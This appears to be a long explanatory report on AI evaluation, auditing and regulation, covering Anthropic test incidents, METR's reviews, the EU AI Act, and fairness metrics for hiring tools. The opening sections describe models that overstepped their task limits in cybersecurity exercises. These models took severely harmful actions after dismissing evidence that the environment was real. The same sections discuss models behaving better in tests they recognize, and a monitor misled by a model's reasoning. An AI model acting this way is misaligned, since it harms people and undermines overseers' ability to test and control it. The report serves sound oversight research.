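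In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in test records that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records of tests and training. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer examination by Claude, which found no other cases as serious.

The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The next month, Anthropic published a risk report on that model, and METR reviewed it. Neither Anthropic nor METR could take the incident into account, because nobody had noticed it yet. The early version may have behaved differently from the one Anthropic released, but the incident would have been relevant to both assessments.

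In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment of the incidents. It had first described them as closer to operational failures, partly because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It now concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they tried to hide what they did, coordinated with one another or had goals beyond their assigned tasks.

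Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Testers can only test situations they have imagined, and an accident can expose a model to one that nobody planned. Anthropic has since added cybersecurity exercises of this kind to its tests, but it expects that other gaps remain.

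The first three incidents involved six of the 141,000 test runs, or about one in 23,500. This low rate is misleading because it mostly reflects how seldom the models encountered the relevant conditions. Most runs probably did not combine an open connection with a task that had no proper solution. When Anthropic simulated a situation of this kind, Claude Mythos 5, the model whose behavior had most worried the company, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

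Anthropic also used the incidents to test its monitoring. It ran an existing monitor, a language model that reviews records after the fact, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, apparently because it accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning that nothing was real. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen did reliably catch the incidents, but Anthropic had built them for this kind of failure, so the result does not show how well they would catch other kinds.

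Incidents are also limited as evidence. These models were running without the safeguards of released products and had been instructed to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use.

### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 showed this when it distinguished conventional tests from real conversations. If a model behaves better in tests it recognizes, testers will underestimate how often it misbehaves.

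In the simplest case, a model always behaves well in tests it recognizes and behaves in the others as it would in real use:

measured rate of misbehavior = real rate × (1 − share of tests recognized)

If the real rate is 2% and the model recognizes 95% of the tests, testers will measure 0.1%, one-twentieth of the real rate. Running more tests of the same kind will make this figure more precise but no more accurate. To correct it, testers would need to know how often the model recognizes a test and how much that changes its behavior. They can read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but models do not write down everything that affects what they do.

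In March, METR (2026) argued that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. This was its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report. The concern especially undermines the third step of Anthropic's argument, because a severely misaligned model could have passed the behavior tests by recognizing them as tests.

The opposite error occurred in the 2026 incidents, when Mythos 5 treated a real environment as a simulation and did things it might not have done had it accepted that the environment was real. Anthropic points out that it trains its models largely in simulations, which may incline them to assume they are in one when they are unsure.

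This makes the results for the newer models hard to interpret. In the simulated exercises, they took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might have stopped if the environment had been real, or they might have mistaken it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

To find out what had influenced Mythos 5, Anthropic restarted it from points in the middle of the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Making the environment look more real had little effect on its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In follow-up questioning, it was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Such experiments can show which cues change a model's behavior, but they start from an incident that has already happened. Anthropic says nobody yet knows how to build behavior tests that reliably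 represent how a model will act in real use.

### The case for evaluations and risk reports

Developers can reasonably reply that imperfect tests are better than none. Tests of dangerous capability show when a model needs stronger safeguards, and behavior tests show whether a new model handles known problems better or worse than the last one. In Anthropic's simulations, for example, the newer models misbehaved much less often than Mythos 5.

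Risk reports also disclose facts that a company could have kept to itself. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several alarming ones from Anthropic's August report, including that AI agents with access to sensitive resources had run without restrictions or monitoring. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months. A report meant only to advertise the company's safety would probably have omitted these facts.

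In a list reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, includes the company's extensive reports among the costly things it has done for safety. He argues that a leading company can raise standards across the industry by showing how to build AI responsibly. That depends on rivals copying the useful practices, and others may be unable to learn from a long report or check it.

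### Access, independence and authority

Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. When a company reports a good score on a behavior test, outsiders can't easily tell whether it trained the model to behave well or only to pass the test.

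Cotra wants outside investigators to spend less effort on approving companies' claims and more on producing evidence and publishing it in as much detail as possible. Other companies could then try the same methods on their own models, independent scientists could draw their own conclusions, and everyone could see which evaluators work carefully. Some details are trade secrets and can't be published, but the examples missing from Anthropic's public report show why it matters who decides what to leave out.

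Access has improved since METR's review of the misalignment argument. In September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The next month, Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported for a Japanese news site. Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic could still redact private information from METR's November review, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether any findings depended on the missing information.

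Anthropic also agreed to let METR investigate the four test incidents, with access to employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents. This addresses a weakness of the earlier reviews, since investigators who can search the original records may find things the company overlooked.

More access does not make an evaluator independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that rules like those for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job, and that Anthropic could take away any power METR has over it.

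METR's published criticisms are some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. It said publicly that Anthropic's report was far from adequate, even though the company could have vetoed the review at the time. METR has also examined more than one developer, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority. METR can publish its disagreement, but it can't stop a company from releasing a model.

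### What the EU code of practice requires

The European Union has given a public authority some of that power. Its AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from high-risk uses such as hiring. The strictest duties for these models apply to those with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the act.

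The code's safety chapter requires developers of these models to:

- evaluate them for at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation
- try to bring out a model's full abilities in these tests, and guard against models that hide them
- use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find suitable evaluators
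- keep monitoring the model after release, and give independent evaluators free access to it for that purpose
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm
- give the AI Office a report on the model's risks, and publish a summary where this is needed to assess or reduce those risks

Few organizations currently do outside evaluations, so the exception for developers who can't find evaluators could matter a great deal. The code also expects developers to use state-of-the-art methods, but experts don't yet agree on what those are. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most standards for managing AI risk were written for narrower systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. A regulator could easily show that a developer ran no tests, but would find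 it much harder to show that the tests were inadequate.

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

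## How regulators and auditors choose among the measures

The EU's code of practice names the risks that developers of frontier models must test for but lets them choose most of the tests. New York City's hiring law instead prescribes a formula, but it lets employers keep using a tool whatever the result.

The choice of measure can decide whether a system looks fair. Imagine a tool that reads CVs and recommends applicants for interview:

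| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Qualified | 240 | 120 |
| Recommended | 180 | 90 |
| Qualified and recommended | 144 | 72 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 22.5% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |

The impact ratio is 22.5% ÷ 30%, or 0.75, which is below the four-fifths threshold. There is no gap in true positive rate or precision. An employer could truthfully publish any of these numbers.

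### Four ways of choosing

Regulators can settle the question in four ways, and many real regimes mix them.

| | Example | Comparability | Fit | Cost | Room for manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law fixes the metric | New York City's impact ratio | High, if everyone calculates it the same way | Poor for systems that lawmakers did not have in mind | Low | Tune the tool to the number, or stay outside the law's scope |
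| The regulator demands raw event data | US crash reports for driverless cars | High, if companies also report how much the system runs | Good for visible events, poor for hidden ones | Moderate, and much of it falls on whoever analyzes the data | Read the definitions narrowly |
| The provider picks a metric and justifies it | EU rules for high-risk systems | Low | Good, if the provider chooses honestly | High for the provider and for any authority that checks | Pick the metric that flatters the system |
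| An expert reviewer judges all the evidence | METR's reviews of Anthropic | Low | Best | Highest per system | Control what the reviewer sees |

For the imagined tool, a fixed metric gives the public one number to compare with other employers' numbers. Raw event data would add little, because wrongly rejecting an applicant leaves no obvious evidence. A provider free to choose would probably report the true positive rate. It might have a good argument for that choice, but it would also know that the other number looks worse.

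An expert could ask who decided that 40% of the men were qualified but only 30% of the women, which none of these numbers shows. If the label comes from past managers' ratings, the equal true positive rates may only show that the tool reproduces the managers' judgment. But two experts might weigh that differently, and few regulators could afford to send an expert to every employer.

### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

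The EU's AI Act mostly takes the third approach. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if people use it in listed fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. An employer that buys a system is a deployer and has fewer duties.

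The Act's main duties on measurement are:

- Testing. Before the system goes on sale, the provider must test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose (Article 9).
- Bias. The provider must examine its data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and must take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them (Article 10).
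- Accuracy. The system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout its life, and the provider must state the level and the metrics in the instructions for use (Article 15).
- Post-market monitoring. The provider must systematically collect and analyze data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, including data from deployers (Article 72).
- Serious incidents. The provider must report these to a national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread violation or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure (Article 73).

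None of these articles sets a numerical threshold that a system must meet. A law that covers both exam-marking software and safety parts for lifts could hardly set one. So a buyer comparing two CV-screening tools may find accuracy stated as precision in one manual and as the true positive rate in the other.

A breach of laws that protect fundamental rights can count as a serious incident, so discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify. Providers will find this much harder to notice than a death, because the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of applicants, and one woman's rejection is not evidence of it. Incident reporting for such systems therefore depends on whether the provider's monitoring can detect the discrimination.

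### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Less than a month before that, the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up enforcement authorities. The requirements now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in the listed fields, and from August 2, 2028 to those in regulated products. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, confirms that employment tools belong to the earlier group. The rules for classifying a system as high-risk were also postponed, so the duties on monitoring and incidents will cover few systems until then.

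The amendments also clarify a grace period. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A CV-screening tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years.

Design is an odd criterion from a measurement point of view, because models can drift without any change to their design. The grace period exempts old, unchanged systems from the duty to monitor, even though they are the most exposed to drift.

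The original Act required the European Commission to write a binding template for monitoring plans. A smaller amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2, 2027, so that providers can tailor monitoring to their own organizations. That should make monitoring suit each provider better, but if providers record different events over different periods, an authority will struggle to tell which of ten hiring tools is the worst.

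### The draft standard on bias

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing technical standards that will fill in much of what the Act leaves open. Companies do not have to follow them, but once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider that follows it meets the part of the Act it covers. The Commission cited the first, on quality management, in October 2026.

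The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by the German standards body DIN, it sets out concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. It covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system, and bias from design choices such as the type of algorithm. Its scope includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", so what counts as bias will depend partly on what the companies specify.

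Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, describes what the current draft asks of a provider:

1. Identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability and age.
2. Choose a metric for each risk and justify the choice. The draft acknowledges that a system cannot do best on every metric at once.
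3. Set the tolerance for error before testing.
4. Test the data and the system's output. Testing outcomes in the real world is only a recommendation.
5. Record all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

The draft also requires the provider to show that the system is acceptable, which matters most when data are scarce. The imagined CV tool found 60% of the qualified men and 60% of the qualified women, a measured gap of zero. But with only 240 qualified men and 120 qualified women, the result is compatible with a true gap of up to about 9 percentage points against women at 95% confidence. The tool would therefore pass if the provider had set its tolerance at 10 points, but fail if it had set it at 5. To show that a tool with no measured gap was within the 5-point limit, the provider would need about 3,250 applications instead of 1,000.

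If the tool were presumed acceptable, it would pass either way, and a provider with almost no data would pass most easily. The monitoring tests that Dolin and colleagues proposed for hospitals start from this presumption. It suits a model already shown to be acceptable, but would be a poor rule for admitting a new one.

Setting tolerances in advance stops a provider from looking at its results and then declaring them good enough, but only if someone can check that the tolerances came first. Otherwise, a provider could run a private trial, see a gap of 8 points, then write a tolerance of 10 points into its bias profile and still technically comply. Medical researchers address this problem by publicly registering their plans before a trial begins. The draft, as Napolitano describes it, has no similar mechanism.

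#### Output and outcomes

The difference between output and outcome is important for a tool that only makes recommendations. Suppose recruiters interview 144 of the 180 men the tool recommends, but only 45 of the 90 women. Then 24% of male applicants and 11% of female applicants get an interview, a ratio of 0.47. A test of the tool's output would not detect this ratio, because the disparity grew after the tool made its recommendations.

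A practical reason to make outcome tests optional is that the vendor has the duty to test but may never see the interview records, which the employer holds. A stricter standard could have required vendors to obtain outcome data from a few customers. The draft's requirements are weakest for outcome tests, the measure closest to what happens to applicants.

#### Who should decide

*Standardised bias?*, an analysis of the standards bodies' role, doubts that these bodies are the right ones to settle such questions. They arguably lack the legitimacy to decide questions about values on their own, but if they wait for companies, unions and campaigners to agree, they may wait forever. The draft avoids this dilemma by leaving the choice of metric to each provider. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, a related draft on risk management also leaves the decision to providers. It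 requires them to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels.

The bias draft has been open for public comment since October. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), any interested party in a country whose standards body belongs to CEN or CENELEC can comment, even if they aren't a member of that body.

Napolitano objects mainly to secrecy. Providers share the bias profile with authorities but not with the people the system is used to assess, who have no right to know in advance which definition of fairness a provider chose or how large a gap it tolerates. Most providers in the listed fields also assess their own compliance, with no outside audit. A provider can decide that its system is not high-risk, though it must document its reasons and show them to authorities on request.

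Both sides could get more of what they want if providers had to disclose counts along with the metric they prefer. Four counts per group are enough: qualified and recommended, qualified but not recommended, unqualified but recommended, and unqualified and not recommended. From these, a reader can calculate every fairness measure discussed so far, including any the provider left out, and the provider can still argue for the one it prefers.

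### The US federal route

The United States has no general law like the AI Act, but the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set rules for the government's own use of AI in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. Under the memorandum, a use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Certain uses, including screening applicants for federal jobs, are presumed to be high-impact.

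For a high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world results
- write an impact assessment covering the purpose, the expected benefit, the quality of the data, and effects on privacy and civil rights, and have someone in the agency who did not work on the system review it
- monitor performance and adverse effects after deployment
- train the people who operate the system, and keep a human accountable for it
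- offer people affected a way to appeal
- seek feedback from users and the public

An agency that cannot see inside a vendor's product can query the product itself and study the answers, or it can give the vendor test data and get the results back. The second option costs less, but the agency has to rely on the vendor to run the test properly and report the results honestly.

M-25-21 does not specify a metric. The 2024 memorandum it replaced required agencies to check certain systems for significant differences in performance between demographic groups. M-25-21 still requires agencies to consider civil rights, but it lets them decide whether that calls for a bias test and, if so, what kind.

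Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that they were following these practices, and must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for example if meeting it would seriously impede critical work, but the agency must publish a summary of its waivers. Agencies also publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, which help outsiders see where the government uses AI and which safeguards an agency has recorded. The inventories are less useful for judging performance, because an agency can truthfully report that it tested a system even if the results were poor.

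Agencies and companies can choose measures using the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST published in 2023. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. An organization first maps the risks of a particular use and then picks metrics, starting with the most significant risks. It should also write down which risks it will not or cannot measure, so that a later auditor doesn't mistake an unmeasured risk for one that was checked and found absent. The framework doesn't set how much risk is acceptable, so two organizations can follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same tool.

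### One hiring tool under three sets of rules

The imagined CV tool would generate different evidence depending on who used it and where.

| | New York City | EU | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the rules apply | An employer relies mainly on the tool for a job in the city | The provider launches or significantly redesigns the tool after the 2027 deadline | A federal agency screens applicants with it |
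| Bias | Impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both combined | A metric of the provider's choice for each risk it identifies | Effects on civil rights, by a method the agency chooses |
| Accuracy | Not measured | Metrics and levels stated in the instructions | Tests before deployment |
| After deployment | A new audit every year | Continuous monitoring and reports of serious incidents | Continuous monitoring, human review and appeals |
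| Required score | None | The provider's own tolerance | None |
| Who sees the numbers | Everyone | The provider and the authorities, with accuracy also disclosed to the buyer | Mainly the agency and OMB |

The EU column assumes that the provider follows the draft standard in its current form.

In New York, job seekers could read that the tool recommended 30% of men and 22.5% of women, but not whether its recommendations were good. In the EU, an authority could learn that 80% of the recommended applicants were qualified, but might never see the 0.75 ratio of women's to men's recommendation rates unless it asked. A federal agency might calculate one of these figures, both or neither.

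The rules also differ on which groups count. New York's auditors would check only combinations of sex and race, even if the tool rejected nearly everyone over 50. The EU's draft starts from a list that includes age and disability, which gives the provider a reason to check for bias against those groups too. The city's fixed list is more dependable for the combinations it covers, because auditors don't have to think of the comparisons themselves, but it leaves out combinations involving age, such as older women.

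None of the three regimes is strictly better than the others at measuring this tool. Only New York's would reliably produce a public number, and only the EU's would hold a private vendor to a tolerance, though the vendor would set that tolerance itself.

### How UK financial regulators judge the evidence

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial companies treat their customers, relies more on expert judgment. It has long said it will not write rules specific to AI, and it applies existing ones instead. One of these, the Consumer Duty, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor whether they do. A bank therefore cannot satisfy the duty simply by showing that a model is accurate, but the FCA does not prescribe one metric for every product.

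Firms found it hard to work out what this meant for AI, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). A parliamentary committee had urged the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, and the FCA did so on October 19, in the form of examples. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) collects good and poor practice from the regulator's contact with industry, its supervision of firms, and its programs that help firms try out AI. The guidance concentrates on three subjects: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. It also warns against "overreliance" on AI providers, according to O'Hanlon's insurance trade report, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026).

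One of those programs is AI Live Testing, in which firms work with FCA staff and technical specialists on systems they want to deploy. Participants first explore the use, then check the firm's testing framework, and finally test the system. The FCA considers quantitative and qualitative evidence, and wants to learn how to turn broad principles into measurable results for customers. It planned two cohorts of roughly five to ten firms each, the first starting in October 2025. According to the FCA's *FS25/5*, a full evaluation is due in the first quarter of 2027, so the October guidance offers lessons from the work but not yet a systematic evaluation of it.

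This approach suits a regulator that does not yet know what to measure. Staff who watch a bank test a lending model can learn which measures predict problems before anyone writes the measures into a rule. But firms apply to take part, so the participants are probably more careful than average, much as the volunteers in the Copilot trials were probably more enthusiastic than average. The program is also partly meant to give firms the confidence to deploy AI, which is in tension with judging whether they should.

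Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial companies, and that lawyers expect tougher supervision and enforcement. The count alone does not show how common or serious the failings are. Examples of good practice give a firm something to imitate, but they make it hard to tell in advance exactly what is unacceptable. That uncertainty will matter more if enforcement follows.

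### Relying on the vendor's word

A firm can only measure what it can observe. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026), the fourth AI survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, found that third parties supply 53% of the AI systems that matter most to respondents, a figure Wraight (2026) also reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the vendor's assurances about them, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news site's account of Financial Times reporting.

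About 100 firms completed the whole survey, and their answers were self-reported. Firms seem more likely to overstate than understate how well they understand their suppliers' products, so the true share is probably below 24%.

These figures show a weakness in any regime that makes a system's user responsible for its results. A bank may have a legal duty to treat customers well but no way to find out how its supplier tested the model. The same survey found that three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. A mistaken assurance from one of them could therefore mislead many banks at once, and each bank would be reassured that its competitors relied on the same company.

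A bank can test a vendor's model on its own past customers without seeing the code. This is usually more informative than the vendor's assurance, because it shows how the model performs on the people the bank serves. But testing takes skilled staff, and it does not reveal when the vendor changes the model. A contract that requires notice of every update would help.

### Research on the choice of measure

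Regulators have hundreds of existing measures to choose from. In *Connecting AI Ethics Evaluations to System Attributes, Hazards, and Harms*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 800 measures that computing researchers had used to assess the ethics of AI. Most dealt with fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and most examined a model or its output. Few considered how the parts of a larger system interact, although the imagined recruiters caused harm through such interactions.

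Many of the measures also had little connection to where people experience harm and came without guidance on setting a meaningful threshold. The lack of guidance helps explain why lawmakers so often name a measure without a pass mark. A researcher can propose a new fairness metric without saying how much unfairness is too much, but a regulator who has to approve or reject a system must decide.

The four-fifths rule provides a threshold, but regulators could set a better one by working backward from the harm. For the CV tool, they could ask how many qualified women lose an interview for each percentage point of difference in the true positive rate. With 120 qualified women, each point means about one lost interview. Someone still has to decide how many lost interviews are tolerable, but the public can understand and debate that question.

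*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a process meant to make expert review more consistent. It covers how an organization built and runs a system as well as the system's results. A reviewer identifies who is responsible for each stage, interviews them with a standard set of questions, rates the system against a table of good practices, and writes a report modeled on accounting reports. The researchers tested the process on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing, and found early signs that it was usable and caught problems specific to each system.

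Two trials cannot show that different reviewers would reach the same verdict. A cheap test would be to have two teams assess the same system independently, then compare their reports before the teams talk to each other.

### What auditors need

#### Access

An auditor who can only send inputs to a hiring tool can, for example, submit pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. Working out how the tool treated last year's real applicants requires the employer's records. An auditor who has those records but no access to the tool can't run the paired test. To find out why results differ between groups, an auditor usually needs both the tool and the records, and may also need the training data and access to the people who built the system.

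Access also has drawbacks for companies, because source code is valuable, applicants' files are private, and every extra person with a copy is a security risk. An auditor can avoid holding the files by having officials run the tests, as in Amsterdam, and an authority could send an inspector to watch the tests.

#### Demographic data

Testing an AI system for ethnic bias requires data on people's ethnicity, which European privacy law treats as especially sensitive. The new Article 4a of the amended AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The European Union extended this exception to deployers and to other AI systems without requiring bias tests in those cases.

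The company may use the data only if it cannot correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymized data. It must limit access, record why it needed the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

The company must also not pass the data to other parties or let them have access to it. This protects applicants, but read literally, it also prevents an independent auditor from holding the records needed to check the company's own bias test. Deletion has a similar effect, because an auditor who arrives a year later may find only the company's summary. A company could reduce the problem by keeping the counts for each group after deleting the individual records, provided the counts are large enough not to identify anyone.

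#### Independence and payment

New York City's ban on financial ties between auditors and employers does not cover the audit fee, which is also a financial interest. Auditors know that an employer who dislikes their result can hire a more accommodating firm the next year.

There is good experimental evidence from pollution auditing that how auditors are paid affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers, working with the state's regulator, instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent technicians to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely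 to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the plants went on to pollute less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of who pays. Pollution is also easier to check than bias, because a technician can return to the same chimney with the same instrument. But a city that requires bias audits could copy the experiment's main elements by collecting a fee from every employer, assigning auditors at random, and having a second auditor recalculate a sample of the ratios from the original records. Large employers could easily afford the fee, but small ones might need a lower rate or an exemption that would leave their applicants unprotected.

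Embedding auditors in a company, as METR has done at Anthropic, improves access but may make them less willing to embarrass the people they work with. A regulator can partly offset this by rotating auditors, but loses some of what each one has learned.

### Adding up individual reports

People treated badly by an AI system may notice problems that no auditor thought to test for. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving people a place to report problems with a particular deployed system and combining the reports over time. If 200 users of the same kind report similar problems, that might justify an investigation, even though a single complaint seldom proves anything about a system.

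In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) work out when such reports can reveal discrimination. As reports arrive, they test repeatedly whether any group makes up a larger share of the reports than of the people exposed to the system, correcting for the number of groups they test. On real data about mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, the method identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data that had first exposed the problem.

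Comparing report rates can mislead because groups may differ in how readily they report harm. Suppose women make up 40% of a system's users and send 60% of the reports. Reports per user are then (60 ÷ 40) ÷ (40 ÷ 60) = 2.25 times as high for women as for men. If women and men who suffer harm are equally likely to report it, harm is also 2.25 times as common among women. If harmed women are twice as likely to report as harmed men, the true ratio is about 1.1, and if they are half as likely, it is 4.5. An analyst needs outside evidence about the groups' reporting habits or must assume a limit on how much they differ.

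People also have to know that something went wrong before they can report it, so reporting is more promising for chatbots or benefit decisions, where people see the answer, than for CV screening. The reporting channel has to work too, as the failed test calls in New York showed.

### Where usage and satisfaction data belong

A system for collecting reports needs usage data to compare each group's share of reports with its share of users. An authority that receives reports of serious incidents under the AI Act also needs usage data to compare providers of different sizes.

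Which regulator oversees a system can also depend on its usage. EU law imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the amended AI Act puts the Commission in charge of AI systems built into those platforms. Usage figures are otherwise uninformative, but using them this way is sensible because a fault in a widely used system reaches more people. The threshold also gives a company near it a reason to count its users conservatively.

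Auditors can learn more from logs of how staff use a tool's advice than from a count of how often they open it. If recruiters follow the CV tool's recommendation in 99% of cases, the human review that a law relies on may be only nominal. High agreement could also mean that the tool is good, so an auditor would want to insert some recommendations known to be wrong and see how many the recruiters catch. In New York, the logs could help to establish whether an employer gives a score enough weight for the law to apply.

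Satisfaction has a narrower role. M-25-21 directs federal agencies to seek feedback from users and the public, and the Consumer Duty gives UK firms a reason to study how customers experience their services. Complaints and surveys can show that an explanation is confusing or an appeal is hard to find, and the people affected are the best judges of that. YouGov's *Consumer Duty Index* measures whether customers trust financial firms to use AI in their interests. A bank can use the results to judge whether people will accept an automated adviser, but customers can trust a lender whose model overcharges them, particularly if they never see what other borrowers pay.
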